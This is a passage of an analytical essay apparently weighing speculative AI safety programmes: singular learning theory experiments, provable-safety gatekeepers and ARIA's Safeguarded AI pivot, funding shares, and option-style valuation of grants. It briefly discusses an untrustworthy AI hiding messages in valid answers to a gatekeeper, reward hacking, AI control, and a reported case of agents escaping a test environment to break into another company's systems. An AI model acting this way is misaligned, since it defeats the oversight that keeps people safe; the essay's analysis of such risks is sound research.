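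The result is competitive as engineering but not outstanding. A rival method that needs no retraining gained 13.2 points on a different reward model, compared with 14.2 here. Another group's model, trained on 40 million pairs, scores 93.5 per cent on the same hard comparisons. Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end chips. The weights worked about as well on smaller and larger models of the same family, so one computation can serve several models, but they gained only 2.8 points on a model from another family. The researchers also used the same benchmark to set the target and to measure success.

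### Does it add anything to ordinary curvature?

The most careful check on what the geometry means came in November from outside Timaeus. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested whether the parts of a model that do a job are also the parts whose parameters have the least room to move. It studied Pythia-1B, an open language model with 154 saved checkpoints from its training.

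They first worked out how the model matches brackets by interfering with its parts, without looking at the geometry, and found a circuit of 26 components out of 144. When they removed the signals that track which brackets are still open, accuracy on closing brackets fell from 61 to 15 per cent. Removing random signals of the same size barely changed it.

They then tracked two measures of each of the 144 components during training. Total curvature is how sharply the model's predictions change when the component's parameters move a little, and causal effect is how much the predictions change when the component is switched off. For each component, they calculated the rank correlation between changes in the two measures from one checkpoint to the next, controlling for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The median correlation was 0.51, and 97 per cent of the correlations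 were positive.

Most of this agreement came from a trend across the whole model. When Ji and colleagues replaced each component's causal history with that of the typical component, the correlation was still 0.50. Total curvature is therefore a much better indicator of when the model is changing than of which component is responsible. A count of the constrained directions, which is closer to the learning coefficient, was more specific to each component. But among the 26 components that match brackets, its correlation with causal change was only 0.09. Those components grew stronger along directions that were already constrained, which does not change the count.

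These results bear on an old doubt about the programme, that it merely renames curvature. The usual reply is that curvature depends on how the network is parameterised. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones changes the curvature but not the behaviour, and *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) cites a proof that such changes can alter flatness arbitrarily. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that the learning coefficient stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates. Curvature can also miss a constraint. If the loss rises as u⁴, its curvature at zero is zero, which suggests that u is unconstrained, but the learning coefficient is 1/4.

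The reply shows that the coefficient is the better-defined quantity, but not that the difference matters in a real model. In Pythia-1B, the difference hardly mattered. When the parameters stayed close enough to preserve the model's predictions, the leading correction to curvature was typically about 0.03 per cent of the estimate. The standard sampling method does pick up more than curvature, but only because it moves each weight by several times its normal size, far enough to change the predictions. Most of what it picks up at that distance is again a trend shared across the model.

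This was one model and one artificial task, and on natural text the match between geometry and causal effect at the end of training fell from 0.64 to 0.16. Higher-order terms may matter more elsewhere. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) studies small abstract computers whose workings are exactly known, and there curvature alone is not enough. The result also doesn't invalidate the retraining experiments, which succeeded whether or not the estimates behind them measured the intended theoretical quantity. But for any new result, a funder should now ask whether plain curvature would have worked as well.

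### Two objections to the theory

Large networks have enough parameters to memorise their training data, yet they usually learn rules that also work on new data. Enthusiasts sometimes presented singular learning theory as the explanation. Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) mainly objects that a low learning coefficient need not mean a simple function. Skalse's example is a 15-parameter model that learns polynomials and has to fit the single point (1, 1). The natural guess is the constant function 1, but by his account the theory favours x⁴. This is because the model builds its x⁴ term by multiplying five parameters together, which leaves many ways to adjust them without changing the function. He also objected that the theorems describe the limit of infinite data, where older theories already explain why learning works.

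Daniel Murfet, who later became head of research at Timaeus, agreed that someone could build such a model. He replied that the coefficient measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct setting within a particular model, and was never meant to measure simplicity in the everyday sense. Murfet thought the theory came close to explaining how a model with too many parameters can generalise at all. He conceded that it was far from explaining why neural networks do so on natural data, and that some popular accounts had misled readers. He valued the theory for explaining sudden changes and new structures during training, and Skalse agreed that it might help there. Experiments since then have mostly tested that narrower claim, so the criticism has damaged the programme less than it might have.

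The worry about infinite data is still unresolved. According to *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, the errors at realistic amounts of data could grow exponentially with something like the number of parameters.

The other objection is that developers train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to reduce the loss, rather than by Bayesian updating. Skalse was not troubled by this, because the two methods tend to find similar solutions in experiments. Others in the discussion thought the gap mattered more than most people realised, since networks sometimes memorise their data even when a general solution is available. Wang and Murfet treat this similarity as a hypothesis, and count their own results in its favour because the new data they derived from Bayesian quantities worked under ordinary training. *Math for AI safety* (2026),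 a survey for mathematicians, still calls the matter "a central open question". Choosing training data may not require a full answer, because a rough guide to the right direction is enough and developers can soon check it by retraining.

### Use by developers

There is no public evidence that any developer uses these tools to make a deployed model safer. In early 2025, Timaeus hoped to demonstrate concrete safety improvements in frontier models within six to twelve months. Two of its projects, both with the UK's AI Security Institute, aimed to distinguish memorised test answers from real ability and to find how far a thief could compress a stolen model. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) has since connected the learning coefficient with compression, but this measurement does not itself protect a model.

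In June 2026, Timaeus's leaders and members of the institute's alignment team founded a larger non-profit, Resolution. In its launch announcement, Resolution acknowledges that no non-profit working on alignment theory has yet changed how deep learning works at the frontier. It adds that singular learning theory might provide "the knobs", meaning when and where to intervene in training, but that the theory cannot determine what behaviour to aim for, even with better measurement.

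In October 2023, a funder could not have known whether the theory's main quantity could be measured in a real language model. By September 2026, the same funder could compare a retrained 9-billion-parameter model's scores with a rival's. Few theoretical programmes produce evidence that clear in three years. Wang and colleagues want to tackle reward hacking next, which would be a much better test of the programme's value for safety. It would also be harder, because a benchmark can vary an answer's style while holding its content fixed, whereas reward hacking often looks just like good work.

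## What has provable safety produced?

Provable safety grew out of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. Engineers have used it successfully for decades on small pieces of software that must not fail. Provable safety researchers want to extend such proofs from software to the effects of AI systems on the world.

A tiny invented program shows how a proof works. An insulin pump must never give a patient more than 10 units in a day. Its program keeps a running total, which starts each day at 0, and handles each request for r units like this:

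```
if total + r ≤ 10:  deliver r units and add r to total
otherwise:          deliver nothing
```

The specification is that the total never exceeds 10. The total is 0 at the start of the day, so the specification holds then. If the total is at most 10 before a request, it is also at most 10 afterwards, because the program either leaves the total unchanged or adds r after checking that the sum is at most 10. The specification therefore holds after the first request, the second and every later one. The proof covers every possible sequence of requests, whereas testing a million sequences could still miss a harmful one.

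This program could still kill the patient. Suppose an attacker sends a request for −20 units. The pump can't take insulin back out, but the total falls to −20. A request for 25 units then passes the check, because −20 + 25 = 5, and the pump delivers all 25. The theorem remains true, since the total never exceeded 10. But the total is only a number in the pump's memory, and the programmer wrongly assumed it would always match the insulin in the patient. Attacks on such devices are realistic. In 2011 Jerome Radcliff showed that he could wirelessly make his own insulin pump give wrong doses (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017, *The HACMS program*).

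### Proofs about real software

HACMS was a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to build vehicles that hackers could not take over remotely. Professional attackers first took control of an ordinary quadcopter in flight. Researchers then replaced much of its software and proved several properties of the new system, including that it would discard any message that was malformed or came from an unauthorised sender. The attackers had the source code and six weeks to work with, but could not break in.

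In the next, harder test, the researchers gave the attackers full control of one section of the quadcopter's mission computer, and did the same on a Boeing helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. The attackers could not get out of that section or disrupt either aircraft. When they attacked from inside it during a quadcopter flight, they destroyed the camera software, but everything the quadcopter needed to fly kept working.

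The barrier between the sections was seL4, a microkernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system. It has about 10,000 lines of code, and the proof that it works correctly has about 480,000. Designing and writing seL4 took two person-years, and proving it correct took eleven more. Verifying everything would take too much work, so Fisher and colleagues recommend verifying the parts on which the security of the rest depends.

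Even good proofs depend on their assumptions. CompCert is a verified compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. Researchers who tested C compilers with random programs found 325 bugs, including a few in CompCert. These were in an unverified part of CompCert and in its model of the hardware. After about six years of processor time, the researchers had found none of the errors in CompCert's verified middle stages that they had found in those stages of every other compiler they tested.

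### The guaranteed-safe scheme

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a way to get guarantees of this kind for AI systems. Their scheme has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, including what nobody knows about them;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
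- a verifier, which proves that the system or its output meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The original plan for a British government programme, Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives an example of a specification. Slightly simplified, it is

P(someone is harmed, but would not have been if the AI had done nothing) < 10⁻⁴

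To use it, someone has to define harm precisely and supply a world model that can predict what would have happened without the AI.

A gatekeeper then stands between the AI system and the world. Suppose the system is balancing an electricity grid. It proposes a schedule for the power stations, together with a proof that, according to the model of the grid, the chance of a blackout stays below the agreed limit. The gatekeeper passes the schedule on only if every step of the proof is valid. Finding the proof may be extremely hard, but a program to check it needs only a few hundred lines of code. The scheme is attractive because nobody has to understand the AI system or trust its goals.

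The gatekeeper can also check one step at a time, which is easier than proving that a schedule will be safe for a year. Before each step, it checks that a simple backup controller could still bring the grid back to a safe state afterwards, and it switches to the backup if the check fails. An untrustworthy system might hide a message in a valid answer. If the gatekeeper requires a proof that the answer is the only correct one, the system can only give that answer or refuse, which leaves almost no room for hidden messages.

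Open-ended behaviour is much harder to prove safe. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it, so the world model would have to be extremely detailed. The specification could instead forbid advice the chatbot believes is harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Nobody has demonstrated a gatekeeper that solves these problems for a general-purpose AI system.

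### When the world model is wrong

The main objection, from Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024), is that a proof applies to symbols and establishes little about the world if the symbols describe it badly. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to rule out failures caused by bugs in the landing software. Their proof did not cover the physical landing or a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would still leave the other four-fifths.

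Biology is further from exact modelling than spaceflight. Dickson argues that precisely predicting how a new virus will affect people would require simulating years of its effects on an entire human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell.

Nora Ammann, who helped coordinate the work on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied that a model can be useful without being exact (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann 2025). It can leave a great deal open as long as everything it states is true. A model that says only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be enough to prove that a machine won't overheat. For a virus, she suggests modelling each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect anyone. This test would wrongly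 reject some useful gene therapies, but it would err on the safe side.

Ammann's reply shows that safety doesn't always require an exact simulation, but we would still need to know that nothing is missing from the model. Dickson had already pointed out that a DNA sequence can also do harm if someone inserts it directly into a cell with gene-editing tools, which a test for cell entry would miss. Ammann accepts that even her simplified test is beyond present capabilities.

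Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the scheme, prefers a target that is far easier to prove. A board of experts would list the safe DNA sequences, and a gatekeeper would let a synthesis machine make only those. The proof is easier because the biology is left to the board's judgement. But *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also includes the ambitious version, in which an AI system would verify that the risk from any given sequence is below a set limit, so Dickson was criticising a version that the paper includes.

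Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model may be wrong, and they show how to allow for it. If the probability of an error in the model is at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that is safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a thousand, the guarantee is about 90 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000. A guarantee of 99.9 per cent over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about one in a million. The proof does not supply ε, so somebody has to estimate it from observation. That estimate may fail when conditions change, which is the weakness of ordinary testing that proofs were supposed to overcome.

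Advocates reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, and that they at least write theirs down where others can challenge them. They would also have a monitor compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a backup when they diverge. One critic, who attended the workshop where the scheme was drafted, commented under Ammann's reply that monitoring would be pointless if anyone really believed in the guarantee. That goes too far, since the insulin pump would be safer with both the proof and a sensor that measures what it delivers.

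The same critic's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when they defend the scheme's feasibility, but about powerful general AI when they defend its importance. Ammann largely accepts the scheme's limits. She thinks it suits electricity grids and supply chains better than chatbots, and says it does not try to change an AI system's goals. She argues that it is important because many narrow applications could add up, and because secure infrastructure would limit the damage a hostile person or AI system could do.

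### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed this idea with £59 million. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the scheme's lead author, and had three parts, each meant to refute a common objection.

The first part would build tools, including a language for world models and a proof checker, to answer the objection that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. The second would use machine learning to train a controller that had proven safety limits and outperformed uncertified controllers in simulation. This was meant to answer the objection that provably safe AI could not compete. The third would get an organisation to use such a system in practice, for example to run part of a power grid, because sceptics doubted that anyone would adopt one.

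Dalrymple also had a much larger hope that rival countries and companies might agree to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with such guarantees. He thought this might happen if the programme convinced scientists around the world that this approach could make superhuman AI safe within 15 years and be profitable enough along the way.

ARIA planned to give £18 million to one non-profit organisation for the machine-learning part, and first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. It cancelled the competition in November 2025, shortly before the deadline. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the skills ARIA wanted to pay for would soon arrive anyway, and that he would probably not choose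 any of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the competition immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

ARIA next dropped the planned second phase of cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment or operations, but the first-phase projects continued. One team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. According to *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, ARIA originally aimed to demonstrate a much less risky way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service. That plan assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Because they did, ARIA turned to cybersecurity, where it thought the need was most urgent.

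Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. Ammann's new plan, *Safeguarded AI*, published in May 2026, moves the £18 million to tools that let large numbers of AI agents write software and prove it correct. It also says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will focus on making society more resilient.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme is due to end in late 2027. According to its funding page, ARIA is currently seeking security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group of attackers will test each system. This approach closely resembles that of HACMS, whose former leader, Kathleen Fisher, is now ARIA's chief executive.

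### Success or retreat?

The change was partly a success. ARIA had divided the work into stages, so it could stop before spending the £18 million (the value of being able to stop is a central idea in option theory). Its reason for stopping favours the tools too, since better AI models make proofs easier to write. Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will also train their models with the tools. A proof checker is harder to fool than a set of tests, because the program has to be correct in every case. A model would therefore have fewer opportunities for reward hacking, though it could still exploit a bad specification, as the attacker did with the insulin pump.

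Companies already use seL4 and similar tools from formal verification. ARIA's own toolkit has gained funding and a wider purpose, but there is much less evidence so far that outsiders rely on it. The decision to expand the toolkit shows that ARIA expects it to be useful.

The programme has retreated from its original goal. ARIA cancelled the experiment that would have tested whether a provably safe controller could compete with an ordinary one, so we still don't know whether it could. Dalrymple expected "many" of the missing skills to be developed without ARIA's help. AI companies have obvious reasons to build models that write code and proofs, but less reason to train controllers that are easy to verify.

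Secure software matters for AI safety because it makes it harder for criminals or foreign governments to steal a powerful model, and for the model to break into other systems. But a verified firewall does not make an AI system pursue what its developers intend. The critic from the workshop thought that better software security would be great but was "not really an AI safety agenda". In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly welcomes AI-built verified software but denies that it can replace work on AI safety.

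The new plan also depends more on alignment than the old one did. The gatekeeper was supposed to make a powerful system usable even if nobody could trust it. One of the open questions Ammann now lists is whether the leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, because how much they can help with proofs depends partly on how aligned and reliable they are.

A funder who supports this work today is therefore mostly paying for better cybersecurity, and can judge the work by whether the verified software withstands attacks. A learned controller running on a real power grid with a proven safety limit would be much stronger evidence for the original idea, but ARIA does not ask for one in its current call.

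## How much money and labour do these programmes get now?

In 2025, the equivalent of about 620 full-time staff (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety at roughly 70 organisations. Two half-time researchers count as one FTE. The researcher who made this count found the organisations with an AI search tool and estimated each one's staff from its website. The count is rough, and it includes one organisation, Apart Research, twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The total had been growing by about 21 per cent a year, so it may be near 750 now.

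Only 21 of the 620, or about 3 per cent of the field, worked at organisations that specialise in agent foundations and related theory, singular learning theory or provable safety. Timaeus had eight and the Alignment Research Center four. Three agent foundations groups (Dovetail, Vanessa Kosoy's group and the one-person Orthogonal) had eight between them. ARIA had one, although it also paid researchers elsewhere.

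Arb Research's 2025 review of technical AI safety groups people by research programme instead of by employer. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, so many of their estimates are wide ranges.

| Research programme | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed-safe AI | 10–100 |
| Learning dynamics, including singular learning theory | 10–50 |
| Explanations of networks, as at the Alignment Research Center | 1–10 |
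| Natural abstractions, including natural latents | 1–10 |
| Agents that can modify themselves and keep their goals | 1–10 |
| Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda | 3 |

The review has no estimate for the rest of agent foundations. Adding the six people at Dovetail and Orthogonal brings the total to between 32 and 189. The total would be at either extreme only if almost every estimate were wrong in the same direction. Adding up the geometric means of the ranges (about 32 for a range of 10 to 100) gives a more plausible total of 72.

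The size of the whole field is also uncertain. The count of 620 includes only 85 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 FTEs, mostly at AI companies, work on adjusting models by giving feedback on their outputs. With another 500 people, the field has about 1,120, and the possible shares are:

lowest: 21 / 1,120 = 2 per cent

middle: 72 / 1,120 = 6 per cent

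highest: 72 / 620 = 12 per cent

The review lists 54 publications under these programmes, including agent foundations, out of about 800 links in total. That share, about 7 per cent, is close to the middle figure. But these lists probably undercount speculative work. Arb Research tried to include early work that is hard to judge, but admits that it "mostly capture[s] legible work on legible problems".

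### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. It gave $409 million in 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from the charitable grants platform Manifund. That figure is the total of two of Coefficient's public grant lists, which omit some large grants. Coefficient has set aside about $1 billion for 2026, but this must cover all catastrophic risks.

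Singular learning theory received very little of the 2025 money. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient's money, lists two January 2025 grants totalling $1,557,000 in *Timaeus — Operating Expenses*. That was 0.4 per cent of Coefficient's AI giving for the year.

In November 2025 Coefficient gave $36.6 million to Redwood Research, which works on AI control, or ways to safely get useful work from AI systems that may be misaligned. This was more than 23 times what Timaeus received, although the 2025 headcount lists ten people at Redwood and eight at Timaeus. Redwood's work is also much easier for outsiders to use. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help investigate, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on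 a $36m grant*.

That same month, Coefficient announced a grant of $160 million to Resolution, the non-profit that Timaeus's leaders helped to found. The grant is about a hundred times the size of the January 2025 grants to Timaeus. Not all of it is for singular learning theory, because Resolution's other founders bring other kinds of alignment research, but a programme that had eight staff in 2025 now has a share in one of the largest grants in AI safety. Manifund also reports that Coefficient is giving $10 million to an institute that the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up.

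The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes the investor Jaan Tallinn's money, is much smaller but more generous to theorists. In 2025, for each applicant, twelve evaluators estimated how valuable further money would be at different levels of funding. Tallinn made similar estimates of the value of deferring to each evaluator, and software combined all the estimates into a set of grants.

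The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommended grants. These are the ones that clearly went to agent foundations or singular learning theory:

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sam Eisenstat's research programme | $593,000 |
| Timaeus | $276,000 |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network (two grants) | $244,000 |
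| David Lorell | $230,000 |
| James Payor | $202,000 |
| Kosoy's group | $140,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,943,000** |

This is 5.7 per cent of the round. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts the AI part of the round at about $29 million, and the share of that is 6.7 per cent. The Topos Institute, Live Theory and PIBBSS (an interdisciplinary research group) do partly theoretical work, and including them brings the total to $3.3 million, or 11 per cent of the AI money. The total excludes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's $1.6 million because the institute has moved away from theory.

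Some of this money was conditional. Timaeus received $70,000 of its $276,000 as a fast early grant, but the other $206,000 depended on donations from other people. Funding for small programmes can also change for reasons other than their results. In October 2026 the fund withdrew a new recommendation for Wentworth, one of the two main researchers on natural latents, because it objected to public statements he had made.

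About 40 people, with a combined budget of roughly $20 million, can now approve the fund's fast grants, which suit cheap early work. The budget was $4 million when the scheme began. The main 2026 round also grew, to $63 million, after Dustin Moskovitz, one of the main donors behind Coefficient, joined Tallinn as a funder.

Public money has gone to a wider range of researchers. The Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK AI Security Institute with government, company and charitable partners, received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The £27 million available averages £450,000 per project.

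The projects cover mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. In one, the physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying a way of training networks whose results should follow a known probability distribution. The project is close to an open question in singular learning theory about how Bayesian learners relate to ordinary training.

The UK AI Security Institute first said it would open another funding round in summer 2026. The institute's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely this year, although other academic grants should follow. Theorists who missed the first round may therefore have to seek money from private donors.

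### New donors in 2026

Several new donors have appeared, but it is too early to say how much they will spend on speculative research. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026. By November the foundation had not published a list of grants or begun accepting applications. It had advertised for a director of formal methods, the field behind provable safety, but later removed the advertisement. It may have filled the post or dropped the idea.

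Astralis, a foundation with more than a dozen donors, plans to reach about $100 million this year, mainly for AI safety and governance in Asia and Europe. Lightcone Commons, a new fund that uses a process similar to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's, expects to grant about $45 million in its first round. Its evaluators include Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, so theorists' applications should at least reach people who understand them.

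A much smaller fund supports research on corrigibility, the property of accepting correction or shutdown. It gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. The low success rate could mean that good projects lack money or that most applications were weak.

Far more money may follow. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. One per cent of that would be $400 million a year, about as much as Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025. The Next Web points out that a fall in AI company valuations would also cut the money for checking those companies' systems.

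### The share of money

Manifund's figures for all the funders in its digest add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1,852 million for 2026. Some grants are counted twice because they pass through two funders, and many of the 2026 amounts are forecasts. In public money, ARIA adds about $20 million a year, if its £59 million is spread over four years, and the Alignment Project adds about $36 million.

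The low estimate for 2025 counts only the charitable grants to Timaeus and agent foundations researchers listed above. The high estimate adds the three partly theoretical groups, ARIA and, as a guess, half of the Alignment Project. In millions of dollars:

low: (1.6 + 1.9) / 566 = 0.6 per cent

high: (1.6 + 3.3 + 20 + 18) / 622 = 7 per cent

The estimate for 2026 depends mostly on the grant to Resolution. If the grant lasts four years and a quarter of it pays for speculative theory, it adds $10 million this year. The high estimate counts all $160 million at once, together with Tsimerman's institute and ARIA. Both assume that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave theorists the same share as in 2025:

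low: (10 + 3.6) / 1,852 = 0.7 per cent

high: (160 + 10 + 20 + 6) / 1,872 = 10 per cent

A few per cent is a reasonable guess for speculative programmes' share of the funding in both years. The totals also include policy work, security and training for new researchers. If only half the money pays for technical research, speculative programmes' share of technical research funding is twice as large.

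Grant figures leave out what AI companies spend on their own staff. If we assume that the 500 people who adjust models cost $400,000 each, that is another $200 million a year, almost none of it for speculative theory. But universities fund much relevant mathematics that nobody labels as AI safety. Watanabe developed singular learning theory long before alignment researchers took it up, and the verified microkernel seL4 also came from outside the field.

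The number of safety papers accepted each year at a group of leading machine-learning conferences rose more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2026, and many of the researchers who wrote them work at universities that appear on no list of safety organisations. Agent foundations researchers also publish much of their thinking on internet forums, where some contributors work unpaid, without a grant or research post, and nobody records their hours.

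### What funders think the share should be

Funders tend to give reasons for supporting theory without saying how much it should get. OpenAI, which contributed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it wants to support conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside the leading AI companies. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026) quotes a further reason, that fundamental breakthroughs could change the alignment problem, so some research should be useful even if today's dominant methods fail. This argument for insurance justifies spending something, but the right amount depends on how likely the dominant methods are to fail and how much the alternatives would then help.

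The Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators came closer to naming a share for theorists, because they had to compare them with all the other applicants. Their main panel of six gave the theorists in the table above 4.8 per cent of the money it allocated. A three-person panel with a special interest in freedom gave them 6.3 per cent, and a three-person panel concerned with fairness gave them nothing. These percentages partly reflect who applied and how much money each small research group could use, so they are weak evidence about what a larger funder should do.

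The arguments for a smaller share concern time and the value of the alternatives. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute moved from theory to policy for the same reasons. Consistent with that view, the freedom panel recommended $1.56 million for the institute and $886,000 for all the theorists combined.

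## Can a research programme be valued like an option?

A funder who gives a theorist a small grant this year can give a large one later, or nothing. Economists value that freedom with a method from financial markets.

A call option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price until a fixed date. Suppose a share trades at $100, and an investor pays $5 for the right to buy it for $110 at any time in the next year. If the share rises to $140, the investor can exercise the option by buying at $110, and gains $25 after subtracting the $5. If the share falls to $60, the investor lets the option expire and loses only the $5. Larger swings in the share price make the option more valuable, because the investor gains more from a big rise but still loses only $5 from a big fall.

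*Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (Myers, 1976) applied the idea to companies. Part of a company's market value comes from investments it has not yet made and may never make. Myers treated each of these opportunities as a call option whose exercise price is the cost of the future investment. The company will pay that cost only if the result is worth more. Myers called such opportunities "real options" when he published the article in 1977. Dixit and Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty*, later built a general theory for investments that are irreversible and whose prospects stay uncertain. Research grants meet both conditions, since money spent on salaries cannot be recovered and the prospects of the research stay uncertain.

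### What the right to choose later is worth

Trigeorgis, in *Real Options*, describes an oil project that costs $104 million and is worth $100 million at today's oil price. A company that had to decide now should reject it. In a year the project will be worth $180 million if oil rises from $20 to $36 a barrel, or $60 million if oil falls to $12. A lease lets the company wait a year and build only if oil rises. It would then pay $112.3 million, the original cost plus 8 per cent interest, and gain $67.7 million.

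The company can value the lease without knowing how likely oil is to rise. An investor could get the same payoffs as the lease by buying 2.82 million barrels of oil for $56.4 million, borrowing $31.3 million of it. If oil rises, the barrels are worth $101.5 million, and the investor has $67.7 million left after repaying the loan with interest. If oil falls, the barrels are worth exactly what the investor owes. Since this costs the investor $25.1 million, the lease must also be worth $25.1 million. Otherwise traders could make a riskless profit by buying the cheaper of the two and selling the other. Building now would lose $4 million, so the right to wait is worth $29.1 million.

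Trigeorgis values several other rights in the same way, taking each one separately:

| Right | How the company uses it | Value added |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Builds next year, only if oil rises | $29.1 million |
| Expand | Pays $40 million to enlarge the project by half if oil rises | $18.5 million |
| Switch | Puts the plant to another use if oil falls | $6.7 million |
| Abandon | Pays in two instalments and skips the second if oil falls | $2.7 million |

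These values don't simply add up, because using one right can change what another is worth.

A research funder has all four rights. It can wait by keeping its money, expand a programme by paying for the follow-up, or abandon it by not renewing a grant. It can also switch, as ARIA did when it moved £18 million from training controllers to building tools for verified software. According to *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, the ability to expand later generally weakens the case for investing now, while the ability to withdraw strengthens it. So a programme is safer to start if its researchers could easily move to other alignment work.

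### A programme in two stages

In an invented example, a programme's early stage costs $2 million and its follow-up costs $30 million. One in ten such programmes is promising. A promising programme succeeds with probability 0.4, and any other programme with probability 0.01. Success is worth $200 million.

A funder who commits to both stages at the start spends 32. The chance of success is

0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.049

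The expected benefit is 0.049 × 200 = 9.8, so the funder loses 22.2 on average.

Now suppose that the early stage shows for certain whether the programme is promising. The follow-up is then worth 0.4 × 200 − 30 = 50 for a promising programme and 0.01 × 200 − 30 = −28 for any other. The funder pays for it only in the first case, and the expected gain is

0.1 × 50 − 2 = 3

The improvement of 25.2 comes entirely from the nine cases in ten where the funder stops and avoids losing 28, as the programme is no more likely to be promising than before.

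### When the signal is wrong

Real signals make two kinds of error. Suppose that the early stage catches 70 per cent of promising programmes and wrongly passes a share *f* of the rest. If the funder pays for the follow-up after every good signal, the expected gain is

0.1 × 0.7 × 50 − 0.9 × *f* × 28 − 2 = 1.5 − 25.2*f*

Missing three in ten promising programmes halves the gain, from 3 to 1.5, even if no poor programme passes. Wrongly passing poor programmes reduces the gain much more, because there are nine times as many of them. The gain falls to zero when *f* is about 0.06.

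At *f* = 0.2, 70 promising programmes and 180 others pass out of 1,000. Following up on those 250 loses an average of about 6 per programme. A sensible funder would therefore refuse the follow-up even after a good signal, so the 2 spent on the early stage is wasted because no result could change the decision.

At *f* = 0.1 the funder shouldn't start, because the expected result is a loss of about 1. But if someone has already paid for the early stage and the signal is good, the follow-up gains about 6 on average, so continuing is right. A funder can therefore make a sound decision at every later review and still have been wrong to start. Adner (2007), in *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes*, calls a process of this kind "rational escalation".

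With these numbers, the follow-up is worth paying for after a good signal only if a promising programme is at least about five times as likely to pass as a poor one. If 70 per cent of promising programmes pass, that ratio must be at least about twelve for the funder to recover the cost of the early stage as well.

Early results might separate good programmes from poor ones that well in a mature field, but a pre-paradigmatic field has no agreed standard of success to check them against. In agent foundations, the signal is mostly the opinion of a few specialists, and it is hard to believe that a promising programme is twelve times as likely as a poor one to impress them. Singular learning theory's retraining experiments give a better signal, although a higher score on a style benchmark doesn't show that a model is safer.

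Adding reviewers may not help much. Suppose a second, fully independent reviewer also approves 70 per cent of promising programmes and 20 per cent of the rest. If the funder requires both to approve, *f* falls to 0.04, but only 49 per cent of promising programmes pass, and the plan still loses about 0.6.

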